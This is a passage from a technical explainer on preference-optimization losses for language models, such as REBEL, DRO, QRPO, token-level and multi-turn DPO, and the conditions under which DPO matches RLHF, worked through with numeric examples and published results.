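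( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log( π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x) ) )²

A policy that fits every gap exactly has an implicit reward that differs from r only by a prompt-only shift, so it is π*.

This loss has a finite target even for a single scored pair (1.386 for C and A), unlike DPO's loss on a single recorded choice. REBEL also works in rounds. In each round, the current policy replaces the reference model and writes one response in every pair, while the other response comes from either the current policy or a fixed dataset. If every fit is exact, two rounds at β = 1 multiply the reference probabilities by exp(r) twice, which gives the optimal policy for β = 0.5. In general, N exact rounds give the optimal policy for β/N.

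Gao and colleagues report better results with REBEL than with PPO or DPO on a summarization task using a 6.9-billion-parameter model. REBEL used a reward model and newly sampled responses, which standard DPO does not, so the comparison with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

### Losses in which Z(x) remains

Much feedback comes as one response and one score, such as a user's thumbs-up. With no second response to subtract, the formula for the reward keeps both the log-ratio and the unknown β log Z(x). In the example, dropping the second term would require impossible probabilities of 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2, which are the unnormalized products π_ref · exp(r/β). With responses drawn from the reference model, minimizing the squared error instead gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.274, 0.342 and 0.385, while π* gives C 0.653. Adding 1 to all three rewards leaves π* unchanged but lowers C's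 probability under the squared-error loss to 0.292, and the larger the constant, the closer the policy stays to the reference model.

Comparisons across prompts fail too. Subtracting the reward of a response to x₂ from that of a response to x₁ leaves β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) behind. Take a second prompt with the same three rewards but reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so that the reference model already favors the best response. Its Z is 9.4 and its β log Z is 1.120. C has a reward of 1.386 under both prompts, yet its implicit reward is 0.592 under the first and 0.266 under the second. A loss that dropped Z would give the first C a 58% chance of beating an equally good response. The implicit reward measures a response against what the reference model tends to produce for that prompt, so it flatters responses to prompts that the reference model handles badly. (Multi-turn tasks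 can leave a similar remainder when the two sides of a comparison reach different contexts.)

### Why sampling gives a poor estimate of Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so we can estimate it by sampling responses, scoring them and averaging exp(r/β). In the example at β = 0.5, 100 samples give an estimate of β log Z within about 0.06 of the true value.

Estimating Z by sampling becomes unreliable when β is small compared with the spread of rewards, because rare responses then contribute most of the average. Response D, for example, has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of log 16. At β = 0.1, D contributes about 1.1 million to Z, and the other three responses together contribute about 210,000. A thousand samples would almost certainly miss D, which accounts for 84% of Z.

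Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, work this out for rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. For n samples, their formula for the standard deviation of the estimated log Z is

√( ( exp(s²/β²) − 1 ) / n )

and it holds only when n is much larger than exp(s²/β²). That threshold is about 2.7 when β equals s, 55 when β is half of s, and 8.9 million when it is a quarter. With s = 1 and β = 0.1 it is e^100, or 2.7 × 10^43, which the paper rounds to 10^40 samples per prompt.

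That figure comes from a requirement on the variance, which depends on even rarer draws than Z does. The mean of exp(r/β) comes mostly from rewards near s²/β, ten standard deviations above average, and the estimate becomes usable once the sample reaches them. That happens about once in 10^23 draws, which is still impractical. A smaller sample usually underestimates Z. A thousand draws typically put β log Z at about 2.5, when the true value is 5. Real rewards needn't have a normal tail, and Z is easier to estimate when the reward has a low ceiling. But a developer who has seen a thousand responses knows nothing about rewards ten standard deviations out, and Z depends on those rewards when β is small.

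### Learning the shift

One way around sampling is to train a second network to predict the shift. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, propose direct reward optimization (DRO), whose data are triples of a prompt, a response and a score. The loss has two things to fit, the policy π and a function V of the prompt:

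½ E[ ( r(x, y) − V(x) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) )² ]

The loss is zero when π is π* and V(x) is β log Z(x), and no other pair makes it zero. If the loss is zero for some π and V, then π = π_ref · exp(r/β) / exp(V/β) on every response. These probabilities must sum to one, so exp(V/β) must equal Z(x). Minimizing the loss therefore determines V without computing the sum over responses that defines Z(x).

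The argument needs data on every response that the reference model can give. If the dataset for the example's prompt contained only A and B, any V of at least 0.265 would allow zero loss, with the remaining probability going to C. That remainder is 0 at V = 0.265 and 0.915 at V = 1.5. A single scored response can't separate V from the policy ratio at all. For C alone, V = 0.795 with a ratio of 3.27 fits the score perfectly, and so does V = 1.386 with a policy unchanged from the reference. In practice, DRO has to rely on the value network to generalize across prompts.

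Like the baseline that PPO subtracts to reduce noise, V depends only on the prompt. Subtracting such a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged when the samples come from the current policy. DRO's responses come from a fixed dataset, however, so removing V or replacing it with another function would bias the gradient, as Richemond and colleagues point out. They also show that the error in log π is at most proportional to the error in V divided by β, so a small β can magnify mistakes in V.

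The DRO paper compares the method with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and, according to the paper, assumes the same Z for every prompt in a batch. The models were encoder-decoder networks of 770 million and 3 billion parameters, and a language model, PaLM 2, judged pairs of responses. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons with KTO at the smaller size and 57.5% at the larger. KTO had less information, though, because it received each score only as above or below the batch average. Sharing one network between policy and value worked poorly. In short runs, the shared model won 55.5% of comparisons with the starting model, while separate networks won 76.6%. So DRO still trains on a fixed dataset, but it brings back an extra network like PPO's critic.

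### Estimating Z(x) within a batch

Reward-weighted fine-tuning starts from the same optimal policy but measures distance to it in the opposite direction, with KL(π*‖π). Minimizing that divergence means maximizing the average of log π(y|x) over responses drawn from π*. Nobody can draw from π* directly, so Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, draw from the reference model and correct with a weight:

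E_{y∼π_ref}[ ( exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x) ) · log π(y|x) ]

This is supervised fine-tuning with each response weighted by π*/π_ref, so in the example C counts 16 times as much as A.

The accuracy of Z(x) matters less here than in a squared-error loss. Multiplying all the weights for one prompt by a positive constant leaves π* as the best policy for that prompt. It only changes how much the prompt counts relative to others when the network can't fit them all. A rough estimate of Z(x) would be enough, provided it is the same for all responses to a prompt.

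Du and colleagues estimate Z from the training batch. For prompt x_i they score all B responses in the batch, including those written for other prompts, and compute

Ẑ(x_i) = (1/B) Σ_j exp( r(x_i, y_j)/β ) · π_ref(y_j|x_i)

They justify it by assuming that the batch is spread uniformly over the space of responses. In that case Ẑ is Z divided by the number of possible responses, and this constant factor is harmless. But the responses are sampled from the reference model, so the formula counts π_ref twice. In the example, with samples drawn for the one prompt, Ẑ tends to 1.25 instead of 4.9.

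A batch of mixed prompts makes the problem worse. A reply about tax law has almost no probability as an answer to a question about the sky, so nearly all of the sum comes from the prompt's own response. The factor exp(r/β) then cancels from the numerator and denominator of the weight, leaving B/π_ref(y_i|x_i). Taken literally, the formula gives a weight that barely depends on the reward. The paper reports scores 7.16% above DPO's on average in tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, but those scores don't establish that the estimate of Z is accurate, since the training data and reward model also affect them.

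### Rewards with a known Z(x)

Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, changes the reward so that Z has a known value. Before training, the developer samples some responses to each prompt from the reference model and scores them. The quantile reward of a response y is then the share of reference responses that score no higher:

q(x, y) = P_{y′∼π_ref}( r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y) ) = F( r(x, y) )

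where F is the cumulative distribution of the reference model's rewards on that prompt. Suppose F is continuous and strictly increasing, and draw y from the reference model. For any t between 0 and 1,

P( q ≤ t ) = P( r ≤ F⁻¹(t) ) = F( F⁻¹(t) ) = t

so q is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards looked like. Z is the average of exp(q/β) under the reference model, and for a uniform q that average is an integral:

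Z = ∫₀¹ e^(t/β) dt = [ β e^(t/β) ]₀¹ = β ( e^(1/β) − 1 )

The prompt has disappeared from the answer. At β = 0.1, Z is 2,202.5 and β log Z is 0.770 for every prompt, and the loss for a single scored response is

( q(x, y) − β log Z − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) )²

A response gains probability if its quantile exceeds 0.770, which puts it in the top 23% of the reference model's responses. At β = 0.01, only the top 5% gain probability.

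The remaining sampling error is in the quantile estimate, where it is mild. With n reference responses, the estimate's standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)/n), which is at most 0.16 when n = 10.

Using quantiles as rewards changes the objective. Quantiles keep only the order of the responses, so a response that is far better than the rest gets the same reward of 1 as one that is barely the best. The optimal policy can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of e^(1/β)/Z, which is close to 1/β. At β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million response such as D can rise only to one in 100,000, however high its score. If the reward is log q instead, Z = β/(β + 1), and the optimal policy is exactly equivalent to sampling 1/β + 1 responses from the reference model and keeping the best. Matrenok and colleagues found that this version did slightly worse in preliminary tests.

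The formula also needs rewards without many ties. The three-response example violates this, since the quantiles are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. For these quantiles, the true Z at β = 0.5 is 4.32, but the formula gives 3.19. For rewards with only a few possible values, the paper proposes estimating each value's probability by counting, but it doesn't test that version.

### QRPO against DPO and REBEL

The experiments started from two fine-tuned models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, and two chat datasets, Magpie-Air with 98,000 training prompts and UltraFeedback with about 61,000. One reward model, ArmoRM, was used to score responses for QRPO and REBEL and to rank nearly all the pairs for DPO. REBEL ran for a single round with a fixed reference model. Each method had 225 training runs, covering nine combinations of learning rate and β and six ways of choosing the training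 responses. The best run was chosen on a validation set. The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, an automated chat benchmark, corrected for response length.

| Model and dataset | DPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

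QRPO leads clearly on Llama. On Mistral the results are mixed, and without the length correction DPO scores higher than QRPO, 49.8% to 46.6% on Magpie-Air and 39.0% to 36.7% on UltraFeedback. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of test cases passed, the Llama model's score rose from 20.9% to 26.1% with REBEL, 30.2% with DPO and 32.7% with QRPO. The test set had only about 114 problems, and QRPO's lead over DPO is not much larger than the spread of the results. Matrenok and colleagues also found that longer responses tended to have higher implicit rewards under DPO, but hardly at all under QRPO and REBEL, which trained on the scores directly.

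These gains are hard to attribute to the exact partition function, because QRPO also replaced the rewards with quantiles and used extra sampled responses, and no run gave REBEL the same quantile rewards. The quantiles were very coarse on Magpie-Air, where one reference response per prompt sufficed. With one reference response, q is 1 if the training response scores at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise, so the data preparation reintroduces a pairwise comparison.

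The best chat results came at β = 0.0003, where β log Z is 0.998. The target log-ratio is then about −3,325 for a training response that loses to its single reference response and 8.1 for one that wins. No model gets near −3,325, and the paper says that training in this regime lowers the probability of most training responses and relies on generalization to move that probability to better responses. It recommends larger values of β, with several rounds and an updated reference model, for training runs that have to serve many tasks at once.

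## Token-by-token generation and multi-turn tasks

The derivation so far treats a whole response as one action. A language model chooses one token at a time, and an assistant that uses tools or holds a conversation also has to react to replies it doesn't control. Applying the closed form to each decision separately shows when the DPO loss remains valid in these settings.

### The reward of each token

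Let the state s be the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and let the action a be the next token, which leads to state s′. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the KL penalty splits into one term per token. Each token may earn a reward r(s, a), although in RLHF the reward normally arrives only with the last one. The soft value V(s) is the highest total, expected reward minus remaining penalty, that a policy can reach from state s onward. It is zero once the response is finished. Working backward from the end, each token is a single decision with reward r(s, a) + V(s′), so the closed form gives

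π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( ( r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s) )/β )

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · exp( ( r(s, a) + V(s′) )/β )

and taking logarithms,

β log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

When we add this up over a response, the intermediate V terms cancel, leaving the total reward minus V(x). Here V(x) is the value of the prompt alone and equals β log Z(x). The sum is therefore the same log-ratio as before, and the DPO loss follows unchanged.

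In the three-response example with β = 0.5, suppose A and B both begin with the token "The" and C begins with a different token. The value after "The" is 0.5 × log(0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 4), or 0.377. Response B then breaks down as follows.

| Token of B | π_ref | π* | β log(π*/π_ref) | r + V(s′) − V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.8 | 0.347 | −0.418 | 0 + 0.377 − 0.795 |
| Second token | 0.375 | 0.706 | 0.316 | 0.693 + 0 − 0.377 |

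The two log-ratios add up to B's implicit reward of −0.101, apart from rounding. The token "The" becomes less likely, although it has no reward of its own, because writing it rules out C.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) worked out this token-level account in *From r to Q*. The Q in the title is the Q-function of reinforcement learning, which gives the value of taking an action and then acting optimally. Their Q is r(s, a) + V(s′) + β log π_ref(a|s), and a language model's raw token scores represent it up to a shift. They also extend the notion of equivalent rewards, treating two token-level rewards as equivalent if they differ by Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. For example, we can give "The" a reward of 0.347 and subtract 0.347 from the second tokens of both A and B. Each response's total stays the same, so the preferences and log-ratios do too. A token's log-ratio therefore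 measures how much the token improves or worsens the model's prospects, and we can't use it to determine which token earned the reward.

The implicit reward of each token can still locate mistakes. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. They then altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit reward dropped at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere, even though the training labels compared only whole summaries. The researchers present a handful of such cases and describe the evidence as qualitative.

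They also show that the response with the highest reward plus β log π_ref is the most probable response under π*. Beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial responses in parallel, should then act like a search guided by a reward model. On 256 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the dataset's preferred ones 10 to 15% more often with five beams than without the search. With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they attribute to over-optimizing an imperfect learned reward.

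The telescoping assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state. Text generation satisfies this because the next state is the old text plus one token. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, extend the analysis to any task with a random start and deterministic, possibly unknown, transitions. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, make the same assumption and improve the bound on how much data DPO needs. Earlier bounds grew with the largest ratio between the probabilities of a whole trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions) under the learned and reference policies. The new bound depends on the largest ratio for a single state and action.

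The trajectory ratio can be much larger than the ratio at each step. Suppose a robot makes 20 choices between two actions, the reference policy chooses at random, and the state records only the step number. A policy that always takes the same action has a trajectory ratio of 2^20, about a million, but a ratio of only 2 at each step. Jia and colleagues point out that language models don't benefit, because their state contains all the text so far, which makes the two ratios equal.

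### When the reply is random

Now let a user or some other environment reply after each of the agent's messages. The agent has to choose its message before it knows the reply, so the next state's value enters as an average over possible replies:

β log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

The log-ratio covers only the agent's own messages, since the replies have the same probability under both policies. Summing over a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) and starting state s₀ gives

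Σ β log( π*/π_ref ) = R(τ) − V(s₀) + Σ ( E[V(s′)] − V(s′) )

where the last V(s′) is the value of the state that actually followed. V(s₀) still cancels between two trajectories with the same start. The remaining terms record how the replies compared with what the agent could expect, and they are generally different for the two trajectories.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to recommend a restaurant. The assistant can immediately recommend a safe choice, for a reward of log 2, or ask about the user's budget. Half of users answer, and the other half leave, for a reward of 0. If the user answers, the assistant can recommend a place within the budget, for a reward of log 4, or one above it, for a reward of 0. The reference model gives each option probability 1/2 at both steps, and β is 0.5. Then V is 1.070 if the user answers and 0 if the user leaves, so asking has an expected value of 0.535,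 and V(s₀) is 0.620.

| Trajectory | Reward | Sum of β log(π*/π_ref) | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends at once | 0.693 | 0.073 | 0 |
| Asks, user answers, within budget | 1.386 | 0.231 | −0.535 |
| Asks, user answers, above budget | 0 | −1.155 | −0.535 |
| Asks, user leaves | 0 | −0.085 | 0.535 |

In each row, the log-ratio is the reward minus 0.620, plus the extra term. The two conversations in which the user answers have the same extra term, so the log-ratios correctly predict an 80% probability that annotators prefer the recommendation within the budget. The predictions are wrong when the user's replies differ. The last two conversations are equally good, but the log-ratios predict a 74% probability that annotators prefer the one where the user leaves.

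No other policy solves this problem. Annotators prefer the recommendation within the budget to the abandoned conversation 80% of the time. To predict that rate, a policy would have to multiply a probability of one half by 16, but it can at most double it, so it predicts at most 59%. If annotators compare all six pairs of trajectories equally often, the DPO loss is lowest for a policy that stays within the budget 86% of the time, compared with 94% for π*.

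Applying the closed form to the whole conversation, as if the user's reply were part of the response, doesn't help either. The resulting distribution requires 89% of users to answer the assistant's question about the budget, which the assistant can't bring about. Because of this assumption, the assistant asks the question 54% of the time instead of the optimal 42%.

### Agents trained on whole trajectories

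One approach is to use tasks whose replies are predictable. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, trained models that solve mathematics problems by writing code and reading the interpreter's output. The same code normally produces the same output, so averaging over possible replies changes nothing and the extra terms vanish. Their loss is the DPO loss on whole trajectories with the interpreter's tokens masked out, so training changes only the probabilities of what the model writes. They trained in repeated rounds and labeled trajectories by checking the final answer. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, this raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. These gains show that preference training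 helps, but they don't isolate the effect of the multi-turn loss.

Another approach keeps the value of the next state in the loss. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), developed for control tasks at the same time as DPO, fits a Q-function to comparisons and subtracts the expected value of the next state from Q to get the implied reward. This handles random transitions directly, and with a single decision it reduces to DPO. Unlike DPO, it requires estimating V during training.

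Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the penalty instead. They argue that DPO can't handle several turns because each state has its own partition function, but their argument applies the single-decision formula at every turn and leaves out V(s′). With V(s′) included, the partition functions telescope whenever replies are deterministic, so the obstacle is randomness in the replies.

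Their method, DMPO, penalizes divergence between occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, with a discount of γ per turn. The closed form then applies to these frequencies and has a single Z for the whole task. Longer trajectories still collect more copies of β log Z. At γ = 0.9, a trajectory of five turns has 4.10 copies and one of ten turns has 6.51. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each trajectory's total reward by its discounted length, which leaves one copy on each side. The loss for a pair becomes

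−log σ( Σ_t β φ(t, T_w) log(π_θ/π_ref) − Σ_t β φ(t, T_l) log(π_θ/π_ref) )

φ(t, T) = γ^t (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

where the first sum runs over the T_w turns of the chosen trajectory and the second over the T_l turns of the rejected one. The weight φ is 1 for the opening turn and falls from there. In a five-turn trajectory with γ = 0.9, the last turn has a weight of 0.16. As γ tends to zero only the first turn counts, and the loss becomes single-turn DPO.

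The closed form for occupancy measures can give an optimum that no policy can achieve. In the restaurant example, ignoring discounting, users would have to answer the budget question 4.25 times as often as the assistant asks it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may be unreachable and that no loss can rigorously optimize the objective in general, but they call DMPO a good approximation.

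The tests covered simulated shopping (WebShop), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). The chosen trajectories came from experts, and many of the rejected ones contained repeated actions or meaningless words. The table gives average rewards over three training runs.

| Test set | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, DMPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
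| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

Most differences between DMPO and DPO are small, and DMPO has an extra parameter, γ. DMPO did much better than DPO when the rejected trajectories were long. This may have little to do with partition functions, since a loss that gives late turns less weight is also less affected by the meaningless text there. The best γ was small when the rejected trajectories were noisy and larger after the noisy ones had been filtered out, which fits this explanation.

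*SDPO* (2025), on agents for social dialogue, uses the same occupancy measures but cuts a segment with the same number of rounds from each conversation, so the copies of β log Z match without dividing by length. It is still unclear whether the optimum is attainable. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) avoids that problem by allowing only parameters that correspond to a possible occupancy measure, but its loss depends on how often the reference policy visits each state and action, which is generally hard to compute.

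### Diffusion models

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step, the model chooses a slightly cleaner image, which is both its action and the next state. These choices are random, but the transitions are deterministic, so the token-level results carry over, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show. However, the starting noise normally comes from a fixed distribution that training doesn't change, so it acts like a user's random reply. If two images start from different noise, their starting values need not cancel.

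Yang, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference*, assume every denoising step has its own reward between 0 and 1. They discount later steps because the early ones set an image's outline. Their objective evaluates each step on states drawn from an older policy, so it doesn't account for how a step affects later states. Without the next-state value V(s′), the normalizer terms don't cancel between steps, and each trajectory keeps its own remainder, β Σ_t γ^t log Z(s_t).

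They deal with this remainder by reward shaping. Like a prompt-only shift, a term Φ(s) added to the reward in each state leaves the optimal policy of their objective unchanged. They prove that, if β is at least 0.56, some Φ makes the preferred trajectory's remainder at least as large as the other's. Dropping both remainders then gives a lower bound on the Bradley-Terry probability, and training maximizes that bound with the loss

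−log σ( β E_t[ log( π_θ(a_t^w|s_t^w)/π_ref(a_t^w|s_t^w) ) − log( π_θ(a_t^l|s_t^l)/π_ref(a_t^l|s_t^l) ) ] )

where t is a random step with probability proportional to γ^t. At γ = 1 this has the form of DPO.

The shaping argument establishes the bound for the shaped reward, but not necessarily for the reward behind the annotators' choices. Adding Φ(s) changes a trajectory's remainder and its total reward by the same amount, Σ_t γ^t Φ(s_t), so Φ can reorder the remainders only by also changing the preference probabilities. The Φ(s′) − Φ(s) term in the token-level account does not change these probabilities, because it cancels along the trajectory. Yang and colleagues report results competitive with strong baselines, which support the emphasis on early steps more than they support the bound.

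Diffusion models for text fill in masked tokens over many steps. *Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition* (Han, Wang et al., 2025) replaces the single optimization problem over all the steps with one problem per step. At each step, the model predicts the finished text from the partly masked text, and the reward scores that prediction. The closed-form solution gives the optimal prediction for each step, and the loss is the KL divergence from a reward-weighted target distribution to the model's prediction. The method works with any numerical reward and needs no preference pairs.

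They prove that the optimal predictions together solve a problem over the whole chain. The reward in that problem is a sum of stepwise terms, each the logarithm of the factor by which a step raises the expected value of exp(r/β_t), where β_t is the KL weight at that step. Each term resembles V(s′) − V(s). If β_t were constant and the predictions at successive steps agreed exactly, the sum would telescope to the original reward minus β log Z. Otherwise, the optimum is for a new reward built from the original, and the new reward may rank texts differently. In their experiments, the method raised the GSM8K score of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, from 78.6 to 81.2. It also improved the predicted activity of designed DNA sequences by up to 12% over the best reinforcement learning baseline.

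## What the equivalence with RLHF claims and which conditions it needs

When a task has no random replies from a user, the DPO loss follows from the RLHF objective by substitution. This derivation alone doesn't show that minimizing the loss produces the policy RLHF aims for. Rafailov and colleagues write that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". They expect its estimates to be consistent under suitable assumptions about the data, and cite a paper on Bradley-Terry estimation for the details.

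Part of the claim needs no assumptions about the data. The DPO loss of any policy equals the stage-one loss of its implicit reward. Conversely, any reward r with a finite partition function has an optimal policy, whose implicit reward is r − β log Z(x). The shift doesn't change the stage-one loss, so that policy's DPO loss equals the stage-one loss of r. The two losses therefore have the same lowest value, and the policies that minimize the DPO loss are the optimal policies of the rewards that minimize the stage-one loss. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) uses this argument to prove that every policy RLHF can produce also minimizes the DPO loss. The argument assumes that the reward model and the policy can be any function, that stage two finds its optimum, and that both methods use the same β.

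This correspondence doesn't settle whether only one policy minimizes the loss, or whether that policy is optimal for the annotators' true reward.

### The theorem and its proof

For a given prompt, the population loss has exactly one minimizer, π*, the optimal policy for the reward r*. The theorem assumes that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with reward r*, that the policy can be any distribution over responses, and that a chain of compared pairs leads from any response to any other. It holds however often each pair occurs in the data. Like the rest of the derivation, it also needs a finite Z(x) and a reference model that gives every response some probability.

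For the proof, let n(y, y′) be the share of comparisons between y and y′, and p(y, y′) the probability that annotators choose y. Let q(y, y′) = σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) be the probability that the policy's implicit reward predicts. Summing over pairs, the population loss is

L(π) = −Σ n(y, y′) · [ p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q) ]

where p and q are those of the pair. Each bracket, with its minus sign, equals the entropy of the annotators' choice plus the KL divergence from p to q. The entropy doesn't depend on the policy, and by Gibbs' inequality the divergence is zero only when q = p. So no policy can do better than match p on every compared pair. π* does match it everywhere, because its implicit reward differs from r* only by a prompt-only shift.

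Any other minimizer must therefore also have q = p on every compared pair. Since σ is strictly increasing, its implicit reward has the same gap as r* on each of those pairs. Adding the gaps along a chain of compared pairs gives the same gap for every pair of responses, so the implicit reward equals r* plus a shift. Each class of equivalent rewards contains only one log-ratio, so the implicit reward must be β log(π*/π_ref), and the policy must be π*.

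The frequencies n affect the value of the loss but not the minimizer. In the three-response example, the lowest loss is 0.591 when annotators compare all pairs equally often and 0.503 when 98% of their comparisons are between A and C, but π* is the minimizer in both cases. Annotators don't need to compare A with C at all, because comparisons of A with B fix π(B)/π(A) at 2.4 and comparisons of B with C fix π(C)/π(B) at 2.667. Multiplying these gives the correct π(C)/π(A) of 6.4.

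The policy class can also be smaller, provided it contains π*. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) starts from the same population loss and shows that DPO still returns the RLHF policy in this case, but that its result depends on the frequencies if the class does not contain π*.

### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose annotators compare only A and C. The loss then fixes π(C)/π(A) at 6.4 and doesn't depend on B at all, so these three policies all minimize it:

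| A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from π_ref | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.653 | 0.500 | 0.561 | 0.795 |
| 0.014 | 0.900 | 0.086 | 0.500 | 0.867 | 0.310 |
| 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.856 | 0.500 | 1.035 | 0.677 |

The last column uses the true rewards, which neither method would have for B. Stage two of RLHF can still distinguish these policies because it samples from the current policy, so a policy that usually answers B incurs a KL penalty even if no annotator has ever seen B. For any given reward model, stage two has a single optimum.

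The freedom remains, though, because the reward model's score for B is a guess. If the score is 0.693, the true value, RLHF gives B a probability of 0.245. If it is 2.355, which would mean that B beats C 72% of the time, RLHF gives B a probability of 0.9. The KL penalty limits the error in the policy when the error in the score is small, but it can't correct a large error in the score.

DPO also involves a guess about B, which comes from how training changes the probabilities. If each response has its own score, adjusted by gradient descent starting from the reference model, the scores of A and C move by equal and opposite amounts and B's score doesn't change. Training then ends at π*, with B at 0.245, but only because B's true reward is halfway between the other two. If B's true reward were 0, training would end at the same policy, but the optimal policy would give B only 0.075. In a real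 network, changes made for A and C also alter B's score, so the outcome depends on how the network generalizes.

Xu and colleagues present a more extreme case. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of one half each and never gives y₃. The dataset contains one comparison, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂. A policy that gives y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ 90% of the time brings the DPO loss to zero because it never gives y₂. RLHF can't produce this policy, because any use of y₃ makes the KL penalty infinite. They conclude that the policies RLHF can reach form a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss. But the two sets differ only because the reference probability of y₃ is exactly zero. If it were even slightly higher, an unrestricted reward model could give y₃ a reward high enough to produce the same policy, and the two sets would coincide.

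Their practical point doesn't depend on the zero. They trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, using comparisons of only some pairs. Both the DPO policy and the learned reward model overrated some responses missing from the data. In one case, DPO raised the probability of such a response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO used a reward model with similar errors, but the KL penalty kept the probability of those responses low. This is evidence about how the two procedures generalize, which could differ with another network.

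*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) requires that, for every response, the ratio of its probability under π* to its probability under the policy that generated the dataset's responses be finite. If π* gives positive probability to a response that the data can never contain, the ratio is infinite and the loss does not determine that response's probability. The paper notes that the original account of DPO does not address this coverage condition.

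In practice, preference data for language models cannot literally meet this condition. Linking K responses takes at least K − 1 different pairs, and a prompt with 10^51 possible responses usually comes with one pair. That pair determines one probability ratio, and the rest must come from generalization across prompts. The same is true of a reward model, but RLHF makes some use of uncompared responses because its second stage generates and scores them, and can do so on prompts without labels.

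Researchers disagree about how badly DPO can fail without coverage. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that no guarantee for DPO's penalized reward is possible when coverage is only partial. The proof finds a policy whose implicit reward is accurate on the responses in the data but which performs badly elsewhere. Gopalan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether DPO training would ever return that policy. The objection is fair, but it doesn't establish a guarantee for DPO.

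One remedy is to collect new comparisons of responses that the policy generates. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue prompts, keeping the total number of comparisons the same. DPO on a fixed dataset reached an average reward of 2.15. A version that replaced part of the dataset with comparisons of newly generated responses reached 2.67, and the gap was larger on prompts from another dataset, 2.46 against 1.71. The same reward model labeled the new pairs and scored the final responses, which favors the second method.

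### Few labels, or labels that all agree

The theorem assumes that annotators compare each pair enough times to show how often they disagree. If C and A are compared only once and C wins, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the policy's odds of C against A grow much faster than the gap. Those odds are 6.4 at the correct gap of 1.386, about 8,800 at a gap of 5 and about 190 million at a gap of 10.

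A reward model without regularization behaves the same way, because it has the same loss. If training stops when its gap is 5, stage two turns that gap into the same odds of 8,800. So one-sided labels affect both methods the same way in principle, but the result is easier to control in RLHF, where the developer can inspect the finished reward model's gaps before choosing β. In DPO, β is part of the loss, and the number of training steps largely determines how far the policy moves.

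One-sided labels do more harm when coverage is also poor. The loss depends only on the ratio of C's probability to A's, so C itself can become rare. A policy that answers C once in a million times, A once in a trillion times and B the rest of the time has a loss of 0.0006 on this record, much lower than that of π*.

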